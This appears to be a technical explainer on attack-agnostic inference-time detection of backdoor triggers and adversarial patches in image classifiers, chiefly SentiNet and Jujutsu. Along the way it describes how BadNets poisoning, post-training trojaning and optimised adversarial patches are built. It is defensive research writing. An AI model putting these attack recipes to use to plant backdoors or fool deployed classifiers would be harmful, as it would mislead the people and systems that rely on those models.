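# Detecting backdoor triggers and adversarial patches at inference time without knowing the attack

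## Poisoned models, trojaned models and adversarial patches

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "stop sign", "toaster" or the name of a person. Several known attacks make a classifier return a label the attacker chose whenever a particular small object, often a sticker, appears in the picture. Detection at inference time means checking each picture for such an object as it reaches the deployed classifier. A detector is attack-agnostic if its builders had no examples of the attack and did not know how the attacker made it.

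Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, proposed what they believed to be the first detector of this kind. They write the classifier as (y, conf) = f(x), where x is an image, y is the label the classifier returns and conf is its confidence. The usual image classifier is a convolutional neural network, in which small filters slide across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where and how strongly the filter's pattern occurs. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. A gradient measures how much one of these numbers, such as the logit for "toaster", would change if another number, such as the value of a single pixel, changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, attackers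 use them to adjust pixels, and several detectors use them to find which part of an image led to the prediction.

### Three attacks

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. Whoever trains the network can add manipulated examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. This can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the network give the attacker's chosen output when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. The main test used a traffic-sign detector and a U.S. dataset of 8,612 images of stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The researchers added copies of stop signs with a Post-it-sized flower at the bottom, labelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 93.7% of stop signs with the flower as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 90.2%,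 against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer checking it on held-out images would have found nothing wrong. A second network, with a yellow square as its trigger, classified a real stop sign near the researchers' office as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence when a Post-it note was stuck on it. Chou and colleagues later tested their detector on the flower backdoor, though they give its target as a warning sign.

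In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) used a three-step attack to alter the weights of a public face-recognition network after it had been trained, which makes it a trojaned network. They did not need the training data or any role in the training.

1. The attacker fixes the shape and position of a stamp, picks a neuron inside the network that those pixels can easily influence, and tunes the pixels until the neuron responds strongly. In the paper's illustration the neuron's value goes from 0.1 to 10.
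2. The attacker makes up for the missing training data. For each person the network can name, this means starting from an average face out of some unrelated public dataset and changing its pixels until the network gives that person's name with high confidence. The images mostly look nothing like the person, but they do the same job in training.
3. The attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output on pairs of images: one with the correct name, and the same one with the stamp and the target's name.

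The retrained network still recognised the people it had before, but it identified stamped photographs of Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott, neither of whom was in its training set, as the target, A.J. Buckley, with high confidence. Across five applications, including speech recognition and driving, the attack added 2.35% to the test errors on average, and about 97% of stamped inputs produced the target output. The whole procedure takes minutes to hours. Liu and colleagues describe the face stamp as a small semi-transparent rectangle, while Chou and colleagues, who reused it in the bottom-right corner of their test images, call it a square.

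An adversarial patch works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% afterwards. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was far less effective than the sticker. They had trained the sticker jointly against five ImageNet networks, including VGG16. It was less effective on software outside that group, fooling a commercial phone app only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

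As far as the image is concerned, all three attacks do the same thing. The object's pixels take the place of whatever lay behind them:

x' = (1 − m)x + m·δ

Here x is the original image and δ is the picture of the object. The mask m is a grid the size of the image, with 1 where the object lies and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the result takes its pixels from δ where m is 1 and from x where m is 0. A semi-transparent stamp uses mask values between 0 and 1.

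The attackers differ in how much else they control. Gu and colleagues could pick any δ they liked, even a flower, because poisoned training taught the network to respond to it. Liu and colleagues fitted δ to the network and then the network to δ. Brown and colleagues had to leave f alone, so δ had to do all the work, and they searched for it by solving

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

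where p is the patch, ŷ the target label, and A the operation that rotates or rescales the patch (the transformation t) and pastes it into image x at location l. E is an average over random images, locations and transformations. In practice the attacker pastes the current patch into a random photograph at a random place, size and angle, computes the probability that the network assigns to "toaster", shifts the patch's pixels in the direction that raises it, and then does the same with the next photograph. A patch that works only on a kitchen table, or only upright, gets a poor average, so the search favours patches that work on almost anything.

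### Why physical attacks look alike

Most earlier attacks on classifiers changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. *DPatch* (2018), which extended adversarial patches from classifiers to object detectors, calls such changes largely infeasible against web cameras and autonomous vehicles. The attacker in these settings controls an object in front of the camera but cannot edit the image's pixels directly. The attack is therefore localized, meaning that it stays within a small contiguous part of the image.

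The attacker usually cannot know what else will be in view, or from what angle and in what light the camera will see the object. An object that fooled the model on only one exact photograph would be close to useless, so the attacker averages over backgrounds and positions. An object is universal if the attacker can make it once and it works on many different images. Brown and colleagues note that one person could design a patch and others could download and print it.

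Printing, distance, glare and sensor noise all degrade a patch's pattern before it reaches the classifier. A faint pattern would probably not survive, so attackers drop the limit on how much each pixel may change, as Chou and colleagues observe, and accept that people can see the result. This may not hinder them much, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a patch can also be disguised. Brown and colleagues made one version of their patch look like a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its power. They suggest that strong patches exist because training gives each photograph a single correct label even when it shows several things. The network therefore has to learn to pick out the most salient item, and a patch can be far more salient than any real object.

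This tendency has exceptions. Brown and colleagues mention eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition only when worn by the person they were made for, and a subtly altered 3D-printed turtle that networks classified as a rifle. Still, when an attack is localized, universal and strong, a defender can exploit the fact that the same object should also determine the prediction on images the attacker never saw. SentiNet does this by finding the region responsible for a prediction and testing whether it also determines the prediction when added to other images.

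### Four kinds of defence

A defender can inspect the model for signs of a backdoor before deploying it. Once the model is running, the defender can inspect each input and reject suspicious ones, or clean each input, for example by blurring it, to try to destroy any trigger before classification. The remaining option is to retrain the model so that the trigger no longer works.

These defenses cover different attacks. Inspecting the model for tampering doesn't help against an adversarial patch, because the attacker doesn't alter the model. Retraining takes data and computing power, and ordinary retraining can leave a backdoor in place. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored U.S. sign network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Cleaning the inputs alters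 harmless pictures as well as harmful ones, and without an alarm, nobody learns that an attack took place. Inspecting the inputs can in principle work against all three attacks, because all three have to put something into the picture.

An alarm identifies a bad input but doesn't show whether the model has been tampered with. A flower on a stop sign, a stamp on a face and a toaster patch are all small regions that force a label, and the detector registers nothing else about them. An alarm is therefore a good reason to discard the image but weak evidence for discarding the model, which may be intact and merely vulnerable to a patch.

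Model inspection faces a related ambiguity, since clean models can resemble backdoored ones. In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the U.S. intelligence community, started TrojAI, the largest public effort on model inspection. The program gave research teams batches of clean and backdoored models to tell apart. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) use "trojan" for any hidden backdoor, however the attacker planted it. They found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and that some of these shortcuts behave so much like planted backdoors that detectors raise false alarms.

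The program settled on two ways of inspecting models. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but it degrades on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would force the model to output a given label, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method. In four rounds on image classifiers in 2020 and early 2021, the Purdue team's inversion methods achieved an area under the ROC curve between 0.90 and 0.92 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Another team's inversion method scored 0.61 in the last of those rounds. Inversion takes a lot of computation, assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label. Detectors also tended to overfit to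 the round they were built for. These results are respectable for screening a model before use, but a buyer could not assume that a model that passed had no backdoor.

The program scored run-time defences and model repairs by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of the attack's success that a defence removes by the share of normal accuracy that it preserves. One method, PSMA, compares the network's internal activations on the incoming image with its activations on 300 reference images. When used to reject inputs, it reached a fidelity of 0.79, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. A variant that corrects the activations instead of rejecting the image scored 0.94 in the report's text and 0.97 in its table. Both versions learned from a collection of 288 sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, so neither is attack-agnostic, and their scores are little evidence of how they would handle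 a kind of trigger missing from the collection. Reese and colleagues write that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. They recommend layers of defence that include checks on where data and models came from, filtering at run time and continued monitoring. They also sketch an arrangement in which a detector that needs little computation rejects suspicious inputs immediately and the slower correction of the model happens later.

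### What an attack-agnostic detector still needs

A detector that works without examples of the attack still needs clean images to learn how the model normally behaves. SentiNet also uses them to test suspect regions, and Chou and colleagues used 100 in each experiment. The clean images should resemble those the model will process in use. When the PSMA team replaced its reference images with ones from another domain, the share of triggered images that still produced the attacker's label rose from about 18% to 29%. PSMA is a different kind of detector, but its dependence on suitable clean data is likely to apply here too.

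Most of these detectors also need gradients, or at least access to values inside the network. An owner who runs the model has that access, but a customer who rents a classifier over the internet and receives only labels and confidences usually does not.

The defender also has to set a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. With no attacked images to calibrate against, the defender has to choose it from clean images alone and hope that attacks score above it. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate (the false positive rate) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. A reported detection rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Chou and colleagues pasted the toaster patch into 400 images, found that it fooled the classifier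 on 338, and calculated the detection rate over those 338, leaving out the attacks that had failed.

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms, because nearly all images in most deployments are clean. At a rate of 5%, a camera that delivers 10,000 clean images a day sets off 500 false alarms, and someone would have to pick out a real attack from among them. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout their program, and that reducing them often takes algorithms that need more computation, which may be too slow for real-time use.

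## Finding the image region that drives the prediction

SentiNet cuts a suspicious region out of the incoming image and pastes it onto other images, so the test depends on choosing the right region. If the region misses the trigger or patch, the attack will probably go undetected, and if it includes too much of the surroundings, the test result is harder to interpret.

### Proposing other labels

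A map of what led to the label "A.J. Buckley" can cover the face in the photograph as well as the stamp in the corner. To separate the two, Chou and colleagues identify what else the classifier can recognise in the image. The attack object is small, so many parts of the image don't contain it, and the classifier has a good chance of labelling those parts correctly. The procedure has three steps.

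1. Selective search, an algorithm for finding candidate objects, uses the patterns and edges in the image to produce a long list of segments. Each segment is a region proposal, meaning a piece of the image that may contain an object.
2. The classifier labels every segment x_p separately and returns a label and a confidence: (y_p, conf_p) = f(x_p).
3. SentiNet drops the segments whose label matches the main prediction y and keeps the k most confident labels among the rest.

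Chou and colleagues recommend setting k, the number of extra labels, slightly higher than the number of classes in a typical image. ImageNet photographs contain about 1.5 classes each, so they use k = 2. For a banana with a toaster patch beside it, the main prediction is "toaster", and the classifier should label a segment around the fruit "banana". The second extra label is the one the classifier is most confident about elsewhere in the scene. A photograph of a single object also gets two extra labels, and at least one of them may be a bad guess about part of the background.

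Selective search takes about 2 of the 2.5 seconds that SentiNet needs per image. A neural network trained to find objects, such as YOLOv3, can propose segments in as little as 0.02 seconds. Chou and colleagues decided against using one because earlier research had shown that an attacker can alter an image to control the position and size of the segments such a network produces. Another option is to slide a window across the image and classify its contents. This saves time only if the windows are large, and a large window is more likely to contain several objects.

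Selective search comes from object detection, the task of finding and labelling every object in a scene. The defence uses it only as a tool, but object detectors can also be the models under attack. The traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues backdoored and the targets of *DPatch* are all detectors. They return many boxes with a label for each, whereas SentiNet needs a single label to explain. When Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on the traffic-sign network, they used stop signs already cropped out of their scenes, so the detector only had to classify them. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well SentiNet would work on full street scenes.

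### Mapping a label back to the image

Once SentiNet has the main prediction and k other labels, it uses Grad-CAM to find the part of the image that supports each one. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method to explain the predictions of convolutional networks. The method produces a saliency map, which scores each part of an image by its influence on a prediction. It builds the map from the feature maps of a late layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, while its feature maps still record roughly where those things are.

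Let A_k be the k-th feature map (this k only numbers the maps and has nothing to do with the number of extra labels), A_k(i, j) its value in row i and column j, and s_c the logit for class c. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂s_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

Z is the number of cells in the feature map, so α_k is the mean gradient of the logit over the whole feature map. The saliency map is then

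L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A cell scores highly when the filters that respond there are the ones that raise the logit for class c. Negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question and located it less accurately.

A network with only two feature maps of four cells each is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that

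A_1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A_2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

so that one filter responds to a patch in the top-left quarter of the image and the other to a banana in the bottom-right quarter. If the gradients of the "toaster" logit over the four cells of A_1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, their mean gives α_1 = 0.5. Suppose also that α_2 = −0.5, because signs of a banana count against "toaster". The weighted sum is

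0.5·A_1 − 0.5·A_2 = [[2, 0], [0, −1]]

and ReLU leaves [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. SentiNet turns this map into a mask by cutting it at 15% of its maximum. Here the cut-off is 0.3, so the mask is the top-left cell.

On VGG16 the map has 14 × 14 cells. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the mask has to be enlarged to match the image. A cut-off as low as 15% makes the mask likely to cover the whole attack object, but the mask then also includes some of the surrounding area.

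Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same cut-off to draw boxes around ordinary objects. On ImageNet's validation images, VGG16's top label or the Grad-CAM box for it was wrong 56.5% of the time. The label alone was wrong 30.4% of the time, so Grad-CAM put a poor box around a correctly named object in about a quarter of the images. Two other methods had higher error rates on the same network, 61.1% and 70.9%. A strong patch should be easier to find than an ordinary object because it influences the prediction more, but these error rates are a reason not to treat the map as an exact outline.

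### Subtracting the other masks

The weights in the example separated the patch cleanly from the banana, but the weights in real networks often don't. Suppose the banana filter also slightly favours "toaster", with α_2 = 0.25. The map becomes [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]]. Both nonzero values are above the cut-off of 0.3, so the mask covers the banana as well as the patch.

SentiNet also runs Grad-CAM for the extra labels, such as "banana". If the weights for "banana" are −0.5 and 0.5, the map after ReLU is [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and its mask is the bottom-right cell. Subtracting this mask from the "toaster" mask leaves only the top-left cell, which contains the patch. In an example from Chou and colleagues, the original mask for a stamped photograph covers both the stamp and the person's face, and the subtraction removes the face.

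SentiNet does this separately for each extra label and keeps the original mask too, so with k = 2 it passes three candidate regions to the pasting test.

Subtraction can also remove the attack object. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) point out in *Jujutsu* that a patch may lie where the maps for several labels overlap. In the example, suppose the weights for "banana" are 0.1 and 0.5, so that the "banana" map is [[0.4, 0], [0, 1]]. With a cut-off of 0.15, its mask covers both nonzero cells, and subtracting it from the "toaster" mask leaves nothing. Chen and colleagues blame this error for many of the patches that SentiNet missed in their tests, but they do not count how often it happened. The original mask offers some protection because it still contains the patch, but it also contains the banana that subtraction was meant to remove.

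*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) adds the condition that the trigger must have recognisable edges so that a segmentation algorithm can cut it out. This seems to overstate the role of edges. In Chou and colleagues' algorithm, selective search only supplies the extra labels, and Grad-CAM determines the outline of the suspicious region. A trigger with soft edges should therefore be a smaller problem than the survey suggests. The survey also describes Februus, a later defence that uses Grad-CAM to find the suspicious region. Februus then uses a generative network to repaint the region with plausible image content, and doesn't try to raise an alarm.

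### Drawing a box around the peak

Chen and colleagues' own detector, Jujutsu, starts from a finer map and ends with a simpler outline. It calculates the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to every pixel,

M(x) = ∂F_c(x) / ∂x

where F_c is the network's output for class c. This gives a value for each pixel of the image, compared with 196 cells in a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map. Pixel gradients are noisy, however, and can fluctuate sharply from one pixel to the next. Jujutsu therefore uses SmoothGrad, a method that adds random noise to the image n times, calculates the map for each noisy copy and takes the average:

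M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise for each copy and σ sets its strength. Normally n is 50. Averaging mostly removes values that spike in only a few copies and keeps those that are high in all of them.

Jujutsu then smooths the averaged map by replacing each value with the mean of the 51 × 51 pixels around it. It finds the highest point in the smoothed map and draws a 102 × 102 pixel box around it, covering about 20% of the image. Jujutsu then runs its version of the pasting test on the contents of the box.

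Smoothing the map helps because a single pixel outside the patch can have a higher saliency value than any pixel inside it. Suppose a row of pixels on a natural object has values 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 and a row inside a patch has values 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. Without smoothing, a box around the highest value would land on the natural object. Averaged over five pixels, the natural object scores 1.8 at its centre and the patch scores 5, so the box lands on the patch. Chen and colleagues expect patches to look like the second row because a patch has to outweigh everything else in any photograph from within a small area, so its influential pixels must be packed densely. On a natural object, they may be scattered across an eye, an ear and the edge of a leg.

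They offer this as an intuition, but their measurements support it. With patches covering 10% of ImageNet images, the complete system detected 91.9% of attacks without this smoothing and 98.4% with it. Detection also varied with the width of the averaging window, from 93.3% at 11 pixels to 97.3% at 31, 98.4% at 51 and 98.0% at 71. A patch much smaller than the window would probably lose part of its advantage, because the average would include its surroundings. Chen and colleagues did not test patches covering less than 5% of the image, which they found too weak to work on most images.

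A larger box detects more attacks but also raises more false alarms. In another test, a box covering 12% of the image gave a detection rate of 91.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.08%. These rates rose to 97.7% and 1.7% at 20% of the image, and to 99.1% and 7.8% at 30%. A small box can cut off part of the patch, while a large one can contain an entire bird or dog, which may then determine the prediction for another image even without an attack.

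The box also has to suit the attack. Chen and colleagues used a rectangular box in Jujutsu when they tested rectangular patches of 36 × 96 pixels. When they filmed a printed patch next to a phone, they enlarged the box to 142 pixels on a side because the patch took up more of the picture. A defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't have the information needed to make either change. Chen and colleagues suggest trying boxes of several shapes at once, but leave that to future work. A Grad-CAM mask has an advantage here because its size and shape come from the image.

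The accuracy of Jujutsu's locator also seems to depend on whether the attacker aims for a particular label. When Chen and colleagues used patches that only had to cause any wrong label, the locator found the patch in just over 68% of the attacked images.

### When the region misses the attack

An attacker can try to manipulate a saliency map, but the map can also go wrong on its own.

One reason is that a map may be too coarse. Chou and colleagues had their weakest results on the backdoored traffic-sign detector, a Faster R-CNN. Grad-CAM drew its map from a pooling layer that reduces the features of each candidate region to a 12 × 12 grid, compared with 16 × 16 in the trojaned face-recognition network. Each cell of the coarser grid covers more of the sign, so a mask around the flower is likely to include parts of the sign unrelated to the attack. When SentiNet pastes that region onto other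 images, the extra pixels affect the result.

Chou and colleagues call this the likely cause, but they did not run the same network with a finer grid. The two networks also differ in task, trigger and how the attacker planted the backdoor, so the grid may be only part of the explanation.

Natural objects can also draw the map away from the trigger. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven saliency methods on backdoored networks, reasoning that a good map of a triggered image should highlight the trigger. In one example, a network labels any picture with a yellow square in the corner as "tench", a kind of fish. When they added the square to a photograph of a harvester, the map highlighted the hay. Across 36 backdoored ImageNet models, six of the seven methods, including Grad-CAM, failed to cover the whole trigger.

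Lin and colleagues drew a box around the most salient region and divided its overlap with the trigger by the total area the two covered. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For Grad-CAM on VGG16 models with a single target label, the average score was between 0.17 and 0.42, depending on the trigger's size and position.

A low overlap score can mean that the box missed the trigger or that it was far too big. To tell which, Lin and colleagues put the original pixels back inside the box and checked whether the network returned the true label. On a ResNet-50 network with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, the overlap was only 0.16, but the network returned the true label every time, so the box was too big but covered enough of the trigger. On VGG16 with a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, the overlap was 0.17, and the network returned the true label in only 13% of cases.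 The pasting test can still reveal an attack when the region is too big, but only if the region contains the trigger.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that this kind of test does not guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. If the hay also contributed to "tench", a map that highlights it is not entirely wrong. They also describe problems with the alternatives. Deleting salient pixels to see whether the prediction changes gives the network images unlike those it was trained on, and retraining it on such images produces a different network from the one being explained. Their objection matters less to a defender than to someone judging maps as explanations, because the defender needs the highlighted region to contain the trigger regardless of what else influenced the label.

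Grad-CAM looks better in Chou and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their attack object was larger. Their toaster patch filled about 25% of each ImageNet image, while the largest trigger in Lin and colleagues' VGG16 tests, a square of 60 pixels, would fill about 7% of an image 224 pixels wide. A large patch optimised to dominate any photograph is much easier to locate with a saliency map than a small grey square.

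Several patches in the same image cause a different problem for a detector that draws only one box. Grad-CAM can highlight separate areas. When Chou and colleagues put two toaster patches in each image, SentiNet's masks covered substantial parts of both 97.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues extended Jujutsu to handle several patches. The extended version finds a patch, repaints it with a generative network and searches again, until the region it finds no longer controls the prediction when pasted into other images. It detected 96.2% of attacks with two patches and 96.8% with three.

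A detector that misses one of several patches can still raise an alarm, since any patch that works alone should fail the pasting test. Missing a patch matters more for repairing the image. After Jujutsu's repairs, the network correctly labelled 77.5% of attacked images with one patch, 73.1% with two and 47.0% with three. Attacks made of separate pieces that only work together are harder to handle, because a box around one piece might look harmless. Chou and colleagues also name disjoint patches as a possible difficulty for SentiNet, and suggest that a finer-grained saliency method, such as Grad-CAM++, could help.

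### Saliency maps for vision transformers

Grad-CAM relies on convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer divides an image into a sequence of small squares and uses attention, a learned mechanism that sets how much each square draws on the others. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps for both kinds of network, using Grad-CAM and Full-Gradient for convolutional networks and GradRollout for transformers. GradRollout multiplies the attention weights by the gradients of the class score and averages the result over the network's parallel attention units.

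They planted the backdoors with an attack that hides the trigger from anyone inspecting the training data. Each poisoned image looks like the target class and has the correct label, but the attacker slightly adjusts its pixels until the network's internal features for it resemble those for an image of another class with the trigger on it. The trigger was a random pattern of 30 × 30 pixels. On images where the attack succeeded, the most salient region in the convolutional networks' maps did not include the trigger, while the transformers' maps highlighted it sharply.

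Subramanya and colleagues then covered the most salient point with a black square the size of the trigger and measured how often the attack still worked. The table gives the averages over ten pairs of classes.

| Network | Type | Attack success before blocking | Attack success after blocking | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
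| ResNet18 | Convolutional | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | Transformer | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

Blocking barely affected the attack on convolutional networks, but it lowered their clean accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points, probably because the square often covered the real object. On ViT-Base, it stopped the attack in most cases and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. CaiT's accuracy fell by 11 points, so even a map that finds triggers well can lead a defender to cover part of the image needed for correct classification.

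These results favour transformers, but Subramanya and colleagues changed the saliency method along with the type of network, so part of the gap may come from GradRollout. The attack they tested also differs from the ones SentiNet targets. They measured its success only on images from one chosen class, such as mountain bikes that the attacker wants the network to label as iPods, and it often failed even there. A weak trigger may share its influence with the object beside it, which would make it harder for any saliency map to isolate. The defence also assumes that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size.

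In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) used known triggers to find a direction in a transformer's activations that represents the trigger. Changing the activations or the weights along this direction consistently altered the backdoor's effect. They also found that transformers process fixed patches differently from stealthy triggers spread across the image. They did not test saliency maps, but this difference is a reason to doubt that good saliency results on small square triggers would carry over to distributed ones.

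## Testing whether the region takes over other images

With k = 2, SentiNet's first stage outputs three candidate regions, all of which may be harmless. On a clean photograph of a dog, Grad-CAM will probably highlight the dog. To distinguish the dog from a trigger, Chou and colleagues test whether the region makes the model give other images the same label.

### Pasting the region onto clean images

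SentiNet takes three steps for each candidate region.

1. It cuts the region out of the incoming image and pastes it onto each of 100 clean test images.
2. The classifier labels the 100 altered images. SentiNet counts how many receive y, the label that the classifier gave the incoming image. These are the "fooled" images.
3. SentiNet fills the same region with an inert pattern, such as random noise, and pastes that onto the 100 test images instead. It then averages the classifier's confidence over them.

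Both steps of pasting use the same formula as the attack itself. If t is a test image, x the incoming image, s the inert pattern and m the mask from the first stage, the classifier sees

(1 − m)t + m·x in the first test and (1 − m)t + m·s in the second.

As written, the pseudocode from Chou and colleagues keeps the region where it was in the incoming image when pasting it onto other images. Chen and colleagues describe SentiNet as pasting the region at a random place. The difference could matter for a trojaned network, because the attacker designs the stamp for one position and it may not work elsewhere.

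The count also includes any test image that already had the label y. This hardly matters with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the backdoored traffic-sign network has only three. Chou and colleagues drew its test images from each class with equal probability, so about a third would have had the label y before anything was pasted. Along with the coarse saliency grid, this may help explain why SentiNet did worse on that network.

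### Why the count is not enough

A small natural object rarely changes the label of another photograph when pasted onto it, but a large one often does. If a dog fills half of the incoming image, pasting it onto a photograph of a teapot may cover the teapot completely. The classifier then correctly returns "dog", and the count goes up.

The inert pattern measures how much of this effect comes from covering part of the image. Noise has no features that the classifier associates with a label, so it affects the prediction mainly by hiding what was there. The classifier stays confident when the region is small enough to leave the teapot visible, but its confidence drops when the region is large enough to hide it.

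The numbers in this table are invented to show how the two measurements work together.

| Region | Images fooled (of 100) | Average confidence with inert pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 92 | 0.85 |
| Small natural object | 3 | 0.90 |
| Large natural object | 60 | 0.25 |

A detector that raised an alarm at 50 fooled images would catch the trigger but also flag the large natural object. Using confidence alone would be worse, since the trigger and the small natural object have almost the same value. Only the trigger scores highly on both measures, because it changes the label of nearly every image but covers too little to hide what the image shows.

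The confidence is only a rough measure of how much the region covers, because SentiNet averages the classifier's confidence in whatever label it returns, even when that label is wrong. If the classifier confidently gave a half-covered teapot the wrong label, the region would seem smaller than it is. The measurement also becomes less useful for large attacks. Chou and colleagues found that the average confidence falls as a patch grows, and that SentiNet could classify partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image as harmless even though they still succeeded 90% of the time. They point out that a large enough picture of a real toaster also makes the classifier return "toaster", so at that size it is no longer clear what counts as an attack.

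The inert pattern must have little effect on the particular network being tested. Someone who poisons or trojans a model could train it to associate the pattern with the target label, and the second test would then measure the pattern's own influence. But the defender can choose the pattern after training and check that the model responds weakly to it. An attacker who doesn't know which pattern the defender will use can't easily train the model to respond to it. Chou and colleagues used random noise by default and also tried a checkerboard on the trojaned face-recognition network, with almost identical results.

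### Fitting a boundary to clean images

SentiNet decides which pairs of numbers are suspicious by finding where the pairs from clean images lie and treating anything well beyond them as an attack. In the plots of Chou and colleagues, a parabola would have separated the attacked images from the clean ones, and an ordinary classifier could have learned it from examples of both, but SentiNet has only clean images to learn from.

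The defender runs the procedure on clean images and plots each as a point, with the number of fooled images on the horizontal axis and the average confidence on the vertical axis. Attacks should appear near the top right. The defender then uses the clean points to set the boundary in three steps.

1. Divide the horizontal axis into intervals and keep the highest clean point in each.
2. Fit a curve to these points by least squares, which means choosing the curve that minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the points.
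3. Choose a distance d that a point may lie beyond the curve without setting off an alarm.

Continuing the invented example, let u be the share of test images fooled. Suppose the highest clean points in four intervals are (0.1, 0.85), (0.3, 0.65), (0.5, 0.45) and (0.7, 0.25). The best curve through these is a straight line,

c(u) = 0.95 − u

although real data would normally give a bend. For the small natural object, u is 0.03 and the line is at 0.92, just above its confidence of 0.90. For the large natural object, the line is at 0.35, above its confidence of 0.25. Both are on the clean side. For the trigger, the line is at 0.03, far below its confidence of 0.85.

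SentiNet measures how far a point is from the curve by finding the nearest point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, one formula gives the distance, which for the trigger is (0.92 + 0.85 − 0.95)/√2, or about 0.58. If the curve bends, SentiNet searches for the nearest point with COBYLA (Constrained Optimization by Linear Approximation), a general method for minimising a quantity under constraints. It minimises the distance to a candidate point that must lie on the curve.

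Chou and colleagues give two versions of the rule for d. In the text, they base it on clean points outside the curve, but in the pseudocode they add up the distances of clean points below the curve and divide by the number of all clean points. The curve follows the highest clean points, so most clean images lie below it, some of them far below. The pseudocode would therefore usually give a larger d, with fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. In the invented example, the two natural objects are 0.01 and 0.07 from the line. The trigger would set off an alarm under either rule, but a weaker attack close to the curve might not.

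*SentiNet* doesn't require the defender to retrain the protected model or collect attacked images, and in that sense it needs no training and no prior knowledge of an attack, as its abstract says. The defender still has to fit the boundary, a small classifier, to data. Chou and colleagues call it a one-class classifier, meaning that it learns from examples of a single class. The defender probably has to refit it for each new network, set of test images or inert pattern. The right-hand end of the curve is likely to be the least certain, because few clean images fool many test images, so a single unusual photograph could raise the curve there.

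Chou and colleagues suggest running the same test on the classifier's second and later choices of label, which might reveal a patch that failed to fool the classifier. They also suggest replacing the suspicious region with the inert pattern and reporting the resulting label, so that the system can still use the rest of the picture.

### Jujutsu's transplant test

In Jujutsu, Chen and colleagues try to keep the pasted region from covering anything important, instead of using an inert-pattern control and a fitted boundary. They compute a saliency map for a clean held-out image, smooth it as they do for the incoming image, and paste the contents of the suspicious box at the point of lowest saliency. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, that point would probably be in the sky. The defender can find these points in advance because they don't depend on the incoming image.

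Jujutsu pastes the suspected region of the incoming image onto two images picked at random from a pool of 1,000. It raises an alarm only if the classifier gives both altered images the incoming image's original label. An adversarial patch should still determine the label when pasted onto background, such as a corner of the sky in a photo of a bird. A piece of a natural object is less likely to do so, because the bird is still fully visible.

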